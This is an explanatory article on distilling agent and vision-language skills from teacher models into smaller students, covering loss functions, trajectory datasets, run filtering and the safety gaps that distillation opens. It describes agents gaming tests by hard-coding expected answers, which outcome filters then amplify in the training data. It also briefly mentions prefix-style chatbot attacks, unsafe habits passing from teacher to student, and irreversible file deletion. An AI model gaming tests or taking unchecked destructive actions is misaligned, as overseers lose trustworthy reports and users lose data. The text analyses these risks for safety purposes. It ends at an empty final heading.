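# Distilling agentic and vision-language skills into smaller models, and what it means for safety

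## What distillation is, and what agents and images add to it

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. The teacher is stronger and usually larger, so the student costs less to run. Researchers developed the method for classifiers, which sort images or sounds into categories, and then applied it to models that translate or write text. Developers now also use it for agents, which repeatedly reason, take an action such as a web search or a file operation, and read the result, and for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. An agent that runs commands can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot can only give bad advice, so it matters what the student learns from the teacher besides skill.

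### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In ordinary training, the developer supplies existing text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to raise the probability of the token that came next in that text. The training target treats every other token as equally wrong.

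Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, replaced the single right answer with the teacher's full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. Their example is an image classifier given a picture of a BMW. The chance that it will label the car a garbage truck is very small, but it is still many times larger than the chance that it will label it a carrot. Such ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises, and the bare label "BMW" discards it. Since a good teacher often puts nearly all its probability on one answer, Hinton and colleagues flattened the distribution with a temperature *T*:

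$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the logit for answer *i* and *q<sub>i</sub>* its probability. With logits of 8, 4 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.98, 0.018 and 0.0003 at *T* = 1, and about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at *T* = 4. The student trains at the raised temperature and then runs at *T* = 1.

They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one that learned from the labels alone made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large network's soft targets, it made 74. They then removed every picture of a 3 from the smaller network's training set. It still recognised most of the threes in the test, and after they adjusted a single number to correct its overall bias against answering "3", it got 98.6% of them right. It had learned about threes from the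 small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

For a language model the same comparison takes place at every token. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \frac{1}{L_y}\sum_{n=1}^{L_y} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid y_{<n},x)\;\|\;p_S(\cdot \mid y_{<n},x;\theta)\big)$$

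where *x* is the prompt, *y* the text that follows it, *L<sub>y</sub>* the number of tokens in that text, and *y<sub>&lt;n</sub>* the part of it before token *n*. The terms *p<sub>T</sub>* and *p<sub>S</sub>* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token, and *θ* stands for the student's weights. *D* is a divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums *p<sub>T</sub>* log(*p<sub>T</sub>*/*p<sub>S</sub>*) over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when student and teacher agree exactly, and it becomes large when the student gives very little probability to a token that the teacher rates as likely.

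### Learning from the teacher's text

The objective above requires the teacher's probabilities at every position, and its standard form also requires both models to use the same token vocabulary. Many of the strongest models are available only as a service that returns text. According to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, distillation from such closed teachers has to rely on text alone.

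The basic technique dates from *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016), which trained a small translation model on a larger model's translations of the training sentences, treating them as the correct ones. The loss is the ordinary one for language models, −Σ log *p<sub>S</sub>*(*y<sub>n</sub>* | *x*, *y<sub>&lt;n</sub>*), where *x* is the source sentence and *y* is the teacher's translation. Between German and English, the teacher's chosen translation held on average only about 1.3% of its total probability, so the student saw little of what the teacher might produce. Students trained this way still did better from English to German than students that matched the teacher's probabilities word by word, and about equally well from Thai to English. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality.

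Distillation can work from a model's text alone, so anyone who can send a model questions and save the answers can use it as a teacher, even without its developer's consent. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this access to the skills of closed models among the main uses of agent distillation, along with cheaper deployment.

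### What an agent's run contains

When the teacher is an agent, the student learns from trajectories, which are step-by-step records of individual runs. The usual format goes back to *ReAct*, in which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted a large language model to alternate written reasoning with actions. The table below shows an invented run of a file-management agent dealing with an old file on a shared drive. Its tools are among those that Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) gave the agents they tested in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*.

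| Part | Content | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | This file may be obsolete. I will look at its details first. | Model |
| Action | `stat_file("q3_draft.csv")` | Model |
| Observation | Owner: finance. Last opened 14 months ago. No backup. | Environment |
| Thought | The file looks unused, but no other copy exists. Archiving is reversible. | Model |
| Action | `archive_file("q3_draft.csv")` | Model |
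| Observation | File moved to archive. | Environment |

The agent then calls `done()`, which ends the run. A thought is text that has no effect outside the model and is only added to what the model reads at the next step. An action is a command that the surrounding software executes. An observation is what the environment returns, such as a search result, an error message or, as here, a file's details. Kang and colleagues write the whole sequence as τ = ((*r*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>1</sub>), (*r*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, *o*<sub>2</sub>), …), with *r* for the thought (the reasoning), *a* for the action and *o* for the observation. They train the student to reproduce the thoughts and actions but not the observations, which the model did not write.

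For its second action, the agent could instead have called `flag_for_review`, which leaves the decision to a person, or `delete_file`. The task doesn't rule out any of the three actions, so in a case like this the agent's habits determine what happens to the file. A closing message that the file has been dealt with would fit all three. Dang and colleagues chose to study deletion because it is irreversible, companies widely give agents the power to delete for legitimate reasons, and few tasks require it.

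Runs also differ from single answers because each action affects what the model observes next. If a student's first action differs from its teacher's, the student gets observations that appear in none of the teacher's runs. This is one reason some developers use on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores the student's own attempts.

Tools are especially useful for small models. Kang and colleagues give the example of asking what $100 invested in Apple stock in 2010 would be worth by 2020. A large model may remember the prices and do the arithmetic correctly. A small model that has only learned to imitate written reasoning is likely to make up a price or miscalculate. If it has instead learned to look up the prices and run a line of code, it doesn't have to remember them or do the arithmetic itself. Yao and colleagues found early evidence that small models can be trained to use tools.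 They fine-tuned smaller versions of Google's PaLM model on 3,000 runs that had ended in correct answers to questions requiring several Wikipedia look-ups. The version with 8 billion parameters (weights) then outperformed every prompting method they tried on the version with 62 billion.

### How images enter a language model

A vision-language model has three main parts, according to *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). An image encoder turns a picture into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), typically one for each small patch of the picture. A connecting layer, or projector, converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then processes the image and text together. In the Qwen 2.5 VL models, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes them, the converted patches occupy positions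 in the language model's context like any other tokens.

The connecting layer can be very simple. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built a model called LLaVA from an existing image encoder and an existing language model, and joined them with a single matrix *W*:

$$H_v = W\,Z_v$$

where *Z<sub>v</sub>* is the encoder's output and *H<sub>v</sub>* the sequence of visual tokens that enters the language model. They first trained only *W*, on 595,000 pictures with captions. They then trained *W* and the language model together and left the encoder unchanged throughout.

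The data for that second stage came from a teacher that could not take images, a text-only version of GPT-4. Liu and colleagues gave it each picture's captions and a list of the objects in the picture with their coordinates. GPT-4 used these to write 158,000 examples, made up of conversations, detailed descriptions, and reasoning questions with answers. The student then learned to produce the same answers from the actual picture. On a test set built in a similar way, it reached 85.1% of the score of GPT-4, which again worked from text descriptions.

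LLaVA shows why a student does not need its teacher's encoder. The teacher provides text about a picture, and the student learns to connect that text to the output of whatever encoder it already has. This holds even when the teacher can take images itself. So if the teacher's developer changes the teacher's encoder, for instance to make it more robust against manipulated pictures, the change affects a student trained this way only through the teacher's text. A computer-use agent reads screenshots and acts by clicking, typing and scrolling, so all its observations pass through its encoder.

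### Why developers want small agents

An agent may call its model dozens of times in one task, so the cost adds up, and many of those calls are easy. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, argues for small models largely on the grounds that most of an agent's requests are simple compared with what a large general model can do. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents Muse Ember, released in November 2026, as a model for the work that agents repeat all day, such as tool calls, routing and extracting data from documents. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $0.14 per task for Ember and $6.95, about fifty times as much, for Meta's larger Muse Wonder (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). They scored 36 and 44 on the firm's general index. The price gap is the incentive to move work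 to small models, however developers train them.

Distillation also lowers the cost of building small models. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), distilling from stronger models greatly reduced the cost and effort of producing the family's small vision-language models, which start at 2 billion parameters.

A small enough model can run on the user's own machine, so private files can stay there and the agent does not wait for a distant server. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from its larger Muse and released for anyone to download. Its intended uses include private documents and personal assistants. *MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent model of 2.5 billion parameters that needs 3.0 GiB of memory when compressed. The researchers measured this on a laptop chip, but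 the figure suggests that the model would fit on an ordinary phone. It solved 30.9% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, well ahead of the other models of up to 7.3 billion parameters in the comparison. Later training sharpened abilities that the small model had acquired in its first, general training but did not reliably supply missing ones, which limits what a teacher can do for a student.

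### Safety training and oversight history

A newly trained language model continues any text, harmful or harmless. Developers change this in post-training, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from chosen examples, which can include refusals of dangerous requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training rewards the kinds they approve of and penalises the rest. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They then put it inside a larger system, often with filters that block harmful inputs and outputs. After release, they monitor its use and correct faults. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this combination of safeguards at several stages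 defence-in-depth. It limits the harm when any one safeguard fails.

Some of this work changes the model's weights, and the rest happens outside them. Luo and colleagues divide an agent into a model, reusable artifacts such as stored instructions and memories, and a harness, the software that runs the loop and executes the tool calls. Filters and permission rules typically belong to the harness. A model's oversight history consists of the tests, monitoring records, incident reports and resulting repairs that its developer has accumulated for it.

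Suppose the teacher of the file-management agent once deleted the only copy of a customer's records. Its developer might log the incident, write a test that recreates it, retrain the model to archive files instead, and add a harness rule that blocks `delete_file` until a person confirms. A student trained on later runs may learn to archive files, because the teacher does so in those runs. But the runs don't include the log or the test, and the student's harness will lack the rule unless someone adds it. Even if the student's developer has the test, they would have to run it on the student, because the teacher passed it with different weights.

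Judging the safety of a distilled agent requires knowing which of the teacher's properties the student has learned, including refusals and bad habits as well as skills, and which checks on the teacher do not carry over to the student. This depends partly on who trains the student. A company that distils its own model has the teacher's tests and incident reports, while an outsider who collected the teacher's answers through a public service has only those answers.

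## What the teacher supplies: tasks, filtered runs and reusable tools

To produce runs that a student can learn from, a developer collects or invents tasks, builds an environment in which an agent can attempt them, has the teacher try each one, checks the results and decides which runs to keep. Language models now do much of this work, including writing the tasks and judging the runs. The best-documented pipelines are for programming, where software tests can check results automatically.

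### Tasks and environments

An agent that repairs software needs broken software to practise on. Earlier datasets started from real bug reports, and rebuilding the version of the program that each report described took a lot of manual work. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead started from 128 working Python projects and added bugs to them. An agent installed each project and ran its tests, and a person then spent about seven minutes per project extracting the correct installation steps from the agent's run. To create bugs, the researchers had a language model insert a mistake into a function or rewrite the function from its description, used a program to delete conditions or change operators, undid past improvements, and combined bugs. They kept a bug only if it made at least one previously passing test fail, and a language model wrote bug reports for the ones they kept.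 This produced 50,137 tasks, cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

Some kinds of artificial bugs train better students than others. In small trials with 507 runs of each kind, students trained on bugs made by undoing improvements solved 9.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, while those trained on bugs inserted on request solved 5.7%. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) compared SWE-smith with a smaller set of real bugs and found that the real ones trained a slightly better student. It also describes a larger collection of real tasks, which raised a 30-billion-parameter student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%.

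For agents that use other tools, the environment is a collection of online services. ToolLLM had gathered more than 16,000 programming interfaces in 2023, but in some later datasets a language model made up the tools' replies. *TOUCAN* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025) used real tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside software. From about 2,800 MCP servers, it kept the 495 that an agent could reach over the web without an access key and that passed testing. These servers offered more than 2,000 tools. Five open models wrote tasks for the tools, and another model call rated each task on criteria such as realism and how easy the answer was to verify. Three teachers (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-32B) then carried out the tasks.

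The finished dataset has 1.5 million runs. Some contain requests that the available tools cannot fulfil, and for these Xu and colleagues kept only runs in which the teacher called no tool. After training on a selection from the dataset, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 70.45% on BFCL V3, a test of tool calling, up from 61.73%. Its score on conversations with several requests rose from 26.38% to 46.50%. Leaving out servers that need a key made the data easier to reproduce, but probably also excluded most private accounts, where a wrong call can do the most harm.

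The choice of tasks can matter more than any later step. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared 95 task sources by training the same 8-billion-parameter student on 10,000 runs from each. The students scored between 0% and 32.3% on a sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-smith tasks ranked first overall, while questions from Super User, a computer help forum, helped most with command-line work. The six sources from AgentTuning, a 2023 collection, ranked between 68th and 95th.

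Raoof and colleagues settled on four sources of tasks, including a Tezos blockchain forum with 997 usable questions. Having the teacher attempt the same tasks more often stopped raising scores at around 31,600 runs. When they had a language model rewrite the 997 questions into more than 21,000 variants, scores kept rising up to 100,000 runs. Their 32-billion-parameter student averaged 44.8% on seven agent tests, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier model trained on open data.

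A developer can also do without tests altogether. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, a project of the Allen Institute for AI, pointed the teacher at a random function in a codebase and told it that there was a problem of a certain type, such as unclear code. The teacher made some change and wrote a description of it, in the form programmers use when they propose a change to a project. It then started again with only the description and tried to reproduce the change. The researchers measured how well the second attempt matched the first:

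$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

*P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> are the sets of lines changed in the first and second attempts, so *r* is the share of the first change that reappears in the second. If the first attempt changed ten lines and the second contains six of them, *r* is 0.6. The method works on any codebase, including a company's private one, and produced more than 200,000 runs. Shen and colleagues estimate that outperforming the previous best fully open coding agents costs about $2,000, including training.

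| Pipeline | Teacher | Runs used for training | Student | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5,016 | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 40.2% |
| Shen and colleagues | GLM-4.6 | about 25,000 | Qwen3-32B | 49.5% |
| Raoof and colleagues | GLM-4.7 | 100,000 | Qwen3-32B | 54.0% |

The scores can't be used to rank the three datasets, because the teachers, starting models and test conditions also differ. Shen and colleagues' student, for example, reached 54.2% when it could read twice as much text at once.

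### Which runs survive the filter

The usual way to select runs is outcome filtering, which keeps only the runs whose results pass a check. Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet make 17,906 attempts at 8,686 program-repair tasks. The repaired program passed the tests in 6,457 attempts, or 36%.

To see what such a filter does to the data, suppose a teacher makes four attempts at each of 1,000 tasks and also succeeds 36% of the time. The tasks in this invented example vary in difficulty:

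| Tasks | Success rate per attempt | Successful runs | Tasks solved at least once | Runs kept, at most three per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 easy | 90% | 720 | 200 | 589 |
| 400 medium | 40% | 640 | 348 | 630 |
| 400 hard | 5% | 80 | 74 | 80 |
| **1,000 in total** | **36%** | **1,440** | **622** | **1,299** |

The filter keeps a task with success rate *p* with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>4</sup>, which is 87% for the medium tasks and 19% for the hard ones. It discards 2,560 of the 4,000 runs and loses 378 tasks entirely, most of them hard. Easy tasks were a fifth of the original set but supply half of the successful runs. Yang and colleagues saw that tasks the teacher solved repeatedly made the student worse, so they kept at most three runs per task, cutting their runs from 6,457 to 5,016. In the example, the same limit lowers the share of easy runs only from 50% to 45%.

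An outcome check covers only the final state, not how the agent reached it. If the file-management agent's task is to clear an old file out of a folder, a test that only checks that the file is gone passes a run that deleted the file as well as one that archived it. A software test passes a correct repair even if the agent opened a file of passwords while making it.

The filter can also make forbidden behaviour more common in the training data than in the teacher's attempts. Suppose that in 32 of the 1,600 attempts at hard tasks, the teacher writes the expected answers directly into the program instead of repairing it, and that this always passes the tests. These runs are 2% of the attempts but 40% of the 80 successful runs. Harder tasks produce fewer honest successes, so the same number of shortcuts makes up a larger share of the filtered data.

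Some checks cover the run itself, but they usually measure usefulness. Xu and colleagues discarded runs in which a tool failed, then had a language model rate the rest for completeness and conciseness (taking no more steps than necessary). An agent that looks up a file's details before moving it takes an extra step, so a conciseness rating could lower the score of a cautious run. Discarding runs with failed calls also leaves the student few examples of recovering from errors.

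Raoof and colleagues instead selected runs by length, keeping those with at least five turns. With the total amount of text held equal, the small student averaged 18.0% when trained on these runs, compared with 14.5% when trained on a random selection. Their final recipe has no step that checks whether the task was solved.

Shen and colleagues found little benefit from checking results. They trained students on runs whose second attempt fully matched the first, partly matched it, or had no lines in common with it. With up to 7,400 runs, the groups scored within 2.9 percentage points of one another. The researchers suggest that a student can learn from even a failed run how to find its way around a codebase and turn an intention into an edit. They expect that correct code may become necessary once a student has learned these basic skills. The evidence that checking makes no difference is fairly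 weak, because each score is an average over only three random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and the differences came close to statistical significance (*p* = 0.066).

If the result holds, a developer could train a student on many careless or unsuccessful runs and still see a good benchmark score, so the score is weak evidence of the runs' quality. To find out what the runs contain, the developer would have to read them or check for specific actions. ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, checks agents against human-written lists of milestones they should reach and "minefields", events that must not occur. A similar list of minefields could be used to filter training runs, though it would catch only the events that someone had thought to include.

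### Choosing the teacher

A stronger model can be a worse teacher. Raoof and colleagues had five models attempt the same mix of tasks, then trained a separate 8-billion-parameter student on each model's runs. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five on the tests they used, but its student came last on every one. On the SWE-bench sample, that student scored 21.7%, against 28.0% for the student of GLM-4.7, an older and weaker model that they then chose as their teacher. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, the GPT-5.3-Codex student scored 3.8% and the GLM-4.7 student scored 8.6%.

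Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern with a different pair of models. GLM-4.5-Air and Claude 3.7 Sonnet perform about equally well as coding agents. When students were trained on nearly 5,000 runs from each, GLM's student reached 38.5% on SWE-bench Verified and Claude's reached 30.0%. The researchers attribute part of the difference to GLM's longer, more detailed written reasoning. When they removed the reasoning from GLM's runs and left only the tool calls, the student's score dropped from 41.0% to 23.0%. Companies that sell access to closed models often hide the full reasoning, which makes those models less useful as teachers and might also explain the poor result for GPT-5.3-Codex.

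A better teacher from the same family can still help when there is enough data. GLM-4.6 is stronger than GLM-4.5-Air, but their 32-billion-parameter students did equally well with small and medium amounts of data. With the largest amounts, the student of GLM-4.6 scored 49.5% and the student of GLM-4.5-Air scored 46.6%. The teachers' 8-billion-parameter students both scored 31.7%.

The developers in these comparisons chose teachers by how well their students performed. They didn't measure how carefully the teachers behaved, and a different model might be the best teacher by that standard. A developer who switches from a closed model to an open one because its reasoning is visible also trains the student on the habits of a model that may have had less safety testing.

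### Tools that the student uses as they are

A teacher can also pass on skills without any training of the student. In *AgentDistill*, Qiu, Juan and colleagues (2025) had a teacher built from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o write small programs while it solved problems. They kept a program if it ran and the teacher's final answer was correct. A language model then rewrote each program so that it no longer depended on the original problem, grouped programs that did similar things, and merged each group into a single tool. The researchers gave these tools to three small agents without changing the agents' weights. At each step, the agent decided whether to use a tool, which one, and with what inputs.

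The gains were largest on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The teacher supplied one tool for it, and all three students used it on every puzzle:

| Student | Game of 24 | SLAKE (questions about medical scans) | PathVQA (questions about tissue images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 34.3% → 82.7% | 61.0% → 68.3% | 45.7% → 52.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.7% → 79.7% | 61.0% → 67.7% | 53.0% → 55.3% |
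| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7% → 64.0% | 49.3% → 59.3% | 46.7% → 50.0% |

The puzzle suits this method because a short program can try every combination of four numbers. The teacher scored 99% on the puzzles, so the students still lost a good deal of accuracy by using the tool badly or misreporting its result. The tools helped less on the medical questions, which also depend on interpreting an image. Llama used a tool on only 24.3% of the PathVQA questions.

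A person can read and test such a tool before any student uses it, and can correct or remove it if they find a fault. The student's next run will then be free of that fault. Removing something a student learned in training is much harder. Shen and colleagues' coding agent learned to finish a task by calling a tool named "submit". When they ran it inside Claude Code, a different program that has no such tool, it kept trying to call "submit". The weights contain no single line that a developer could delete to remove this habit, so the developer has to retrain the model or work around the habit in the surrounding software.

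The student, however, is poorly placed to judge the code it runs. A model that solves a fifth of the puzzles by itself is unlikely to notice an error in a program that solves nearly all of them, or a line that does something unrelated. Checking the teacher's answers offers only partial protection, because the merged tool is new code written after that check. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, the teacher had written one program that finds bright areas in a brain MRI scan and another that analyses the left half of the brain. The merged tool can analyse any region in several ways, with adjustable thresholds, and the researchers suggest using it on CT scans too. A correct answer about one MRI scan is no evidence that the tool works for these other uses. Someone else has to test them separately, because the student cannot be relied on to do it.

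### Notes from the teacher's runs

Written notes work similarly but leave more for the student to do. Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Agent Memory Distillation*, had GPT-5-mini turn its successful runs into notes at three levels of detail:

- A workflow note describes in ordinary language how to carry out a whole task, with placeholders for names, passwords and file locations.
- A subtask note contains the code that the teacher used for one part, such as logging in, together with the replies it received.
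- A function note shows a correct call to one particular tool.

Software compares the new task with the stored notes and gives the student the closest workflow and subtask notes before it starts. The software adds a function note only after a call to that function has failed.

On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps such as email and payments, the notes raised Qwen3-4B's score from 14.9% to 49.4%, almost matching the teacher's 50.0%. Gemma4-E4B's score rose from 24.4% to 54.2%, above the teacher's. The average gain across four students was 27.2 percentage points on AppWorld but only 3.4 on ToolSandbox. Notes drawn from Qwen3-4B's own runs raised its score only to 16.1%, because it had few successes to learn from.

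In these main experiments, the notes came from the same tasks that the students then had to solve. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, without giving it notes from the task it was solving. With notes from 70% of the tasks, it scored 41.1% on the other 30%, against 16.1% without notes. With notes from every task except the one being solved, it scored 46.4%. Most of the gain therefore comes from methods that carry over to new tasks.

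A note can make an agent safer as well as more capable. In one task, a user asked an agent to approve the payment requests received in the current month. Without notes, Qwen3-4B went through all 38 pending requests. A workflow note led it to filter by date, which left 19. The note also includes an instruction to always fetch the payment app's password from the user's stored passwords. This is the intended way to log in to the app in AppWorld, but a real user might prefer to be asked first. The instruction is a sentence in a text file, so a developer can read and change it. Small collections of notes are manageable to read. *DuoMem* (2026), which describes a similar method, reports that the teacher's notes for a whole set of tasks usually take up a few megabytes.

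Small models have trouble judging whether a note fits their situation. When Kim and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B up to five examples for each part of a task instead of the single best match, its score fell from 49.4% to 33.3%. With notes made by an older method, ReasoningBank, it scored 10.7%, which was worse than with no notes. Luo and colleagues recommend storing each note with the context it came from, so that the student can better tell whether a convention applies to its current tools.

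The strength of the teacher mattered here too, but its effect depended on the student. Qwen3-8B scored 58.9% with notes from GPT-5.5, which solved 91.1% of the AppWorld tasks itself, and 51.8% with notes from GPT-5-mini. The smaller Qwen3-4B scored slightly lower with GPT-5.5's notes (47.0%) than with GPT-5-mini's (49.4%).

Kim and colleagues also used only successful runs, so a careless method that happened to work can end up in a note, just as it can in training data. A reviewer is more likely to find it in a note, where the method is described in a few lines. The notes don't change while the student works, so if a student causes damage by following one, that note stays in the collection for the next task until a person removes it.

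## Training a student to imitate recorded runs

The simplest way to use the teacher's collected and filtered runs is to train the student to write what the teacher wrote. Small Qwen and Llama models learned this way from the reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). The method is off-policy, meaning the student learns from the teacher's attempts and makes none of its own during training.

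### The imitation loss

For an agent's runs, Kang and colleagues write the text-only objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{L_\tau}\log p_S(r_t,a_t\mid x,\tau_{<t};\theta)$$

Here *x* is the task, *τ* is one of the teacher's runs, and *L<sub>τ</sub>* is the number of steps in that run. The thought and action at step *t* are *r<sub>t</sub>* and *a<sub>t</sub>*, and *τ<sub>&lt;t</sub>* is everything before that step. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over tasks and runs. The probability of a thought and action together is the product of the probabilities of their tokens, so its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

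The student receives the observations as input, as part of *τ<sub>&lt;t</sub>*, but isn't trained to produce them, because the environment supplies them when the agent runs. The training program multiplies the loss on each token by a mask, which is 1 for thoughts and actions and 0 for observations. *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) adds that without the mask, the student might overfit to the particular observations in the training runs.

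Suppose the file-management agent's call to `archive_file` consists of three tokens, followed by an observation. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Token | Written by | Student's probability | −ln(probability) | Cost after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `archive` | Model | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| `_file` | Model | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| `("q3_draft.csv")` | Model | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
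| File | Environment | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 |
| moved | Environment | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **5.63** | **1.02** |

Without the mask, more than four-fifths of the loss would come from text that the student never has to write. The share could be far higher for an agent that reads long web pages.

Every remaining token has the same weight in the loss, whatever its consequences. Suppose that after some training the student gives `archive` a probability of 0.9 and `delete` 0.1. The loss on that token is then 0.11, the same as for an equally slight uncertainty about the wording of a thought. If the software picks tokens according to their probabilities, the student will delete the file in about one in ten such cases. The average loss over thousands of tokens is therefore a poor measure of how well the student predicts the few that decide what happens to a file.

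### Agents compared with students that only reason

Kang and colleagues used this loss to test whether very small models could learn to act as agents. The teacher was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the students were versions of the same model with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agent took up to five steps, and at each one it wrote a thought and a short Python program that could do a calculation or search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The teacher made one attempt at each of 1,000 HotPotQA questions, which require combining two facts, and 2,000 mathematics problems from the MATH collection. The students learned from the roughly 2,000 runs that ended in a correct answer.

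The researchers trained the students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. When they instead updated all the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter student, its average score was 26.2%, compared with 29.1% with LoRA. They suspect that full training overfits more easily, though they did not tune its settings further.

For comparison, they trained the same models on the teacher's step-by-step written solutions, without any tools. They then tested all the students on eight sets of questions. Two came from the same sources as the training questions. The other six came from different sources: three sets of factual questions, one set of arithmetic with large numbers (GSM-Hard) and two sets of olympiad-level problems (AIME and OlymMATH). The table shows average scores across all eight. The last column includes two additions to the method,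 described below.

| Student | Reasoning text only | Agent before training | Agent after training | Agent with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 13.6% | 1.8% | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| 1.5B | 21.2% | 7.9% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| 3B | 27.7% | 21.2% | 33.6% | 36.6% |
| 7B | 33.5% | 36.5% | 39.9% | 42.6% |

With both additions, each agent did at least as well as the reasoning-only student of the next larger size. The 7B agent outscored the 32B teacher when the teacher had no tools (39.5%), but not when the teacher worked as an agent (46.0%).

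Part of this advantage comes from the tools rather than the training. With only a prompt, the 7B model already scored 36.5% as an agent, more than it scored after training on reasoning text. The smaller models mostly failed as agents before training, often because they wrote code that the software could not read, so much of their gain probably came from learning to use the tools at all.

The reasoning-only students are also a fairly weak comparison. Qwen's developers had already trained these models extensively on written reasoning, and more of it lowered the 3B model's average from 29.2% to 27.7%. When Kang and colleagues gave the reasoning-only students relevant Wikipedia passages with each question, the 3B student's average rose to 28.5% but the 7B student's fell to 32.1%. The passages helped on HotPotQA and hurt in mathematics. An agent can decide whether to search, and can search again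 after reading the first result.

The agents' skills carried over to harder questions than those they had trained on. On MuSiQue, where each question requires three facts, the 3B agent with both additions scored 15.8% and the reasoning-only student 6.4%. On AIME they scored 15.6% and 5.6%, which is 14 and 5 correct answers out of 90. With so few questions, luck could matter, so the researchers ran the agent on AIME five times with different random seeds. It averaged 14.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. All five runs used the same trained student, so they don't measure how much the score would vary between training runs with different seeds.

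### Two additions to the method

Kang and colleagues noticed that their teacher was worse at mathematics as an agent. On the harder MATH problems, it solved 71.1% by written reasoning and 58.4% with tools. Its written solutions tended to begin with a plan ("To solve this problem, we need to identify…"), but as an agent it often went straight to a calculation. A student trained to imitate the agent's runs would learn this habit too.

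Their remedy, the first-thought prefix, changes only how the teacher produces its runs. The teacher starts a written solution in the ordinary way. The researchers copy the first step of that solution to the beginning of the agent's first thought, and the teacher continues from there as an agent. This raised the teacher's success rate on the harder problems to 67.1%. The idea comes from attacks on chatbots, in which an attacker supplies the opening words of a compliant answer and the model continues from them. The student needs no prefix when it runs, because it has learned to begin with a plan.

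One problem was to find the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The 3B student trained on ordinary runs computed the matrix's eigenvalues, the wrong quantity, and answered 2. The student trained on prefixed runs first reasoned that the problem called for singular values and got the correct answer, 4.

The other addition, self-consistent action generation, applies when the student runs. At each step, the student writes eight different thoughts, each with its own program, instead of one. The software executes all eight programs, discards those that produce errors, and picks an action that gave the most common result among the rest.

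The prefix raised the 3B student's average from 33.6% to 34.5%, and adding self-consistent actions raised it to 36.6%. The 7B student gained 2.4 points from the prefix but only about 0.3 more from self-consistent actions, perhaps because it already wrote fewer faulty programs.

Writing eight candidates takes more compute at each step, which offsets some of the compute saved by using a small model. The method also has to run the candidates before choosing among them. This did no harm in these experiments, where the programs only calculated or searched. On a shared drive, however, a candidate might delete a file, and discarding that candidate would not restore the file. Kang and colleagues warn that unsafe operations by small agents can be irreversible and suggest running their code in a sandbox, where it cannot affect anything else.

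### Where the students fell short

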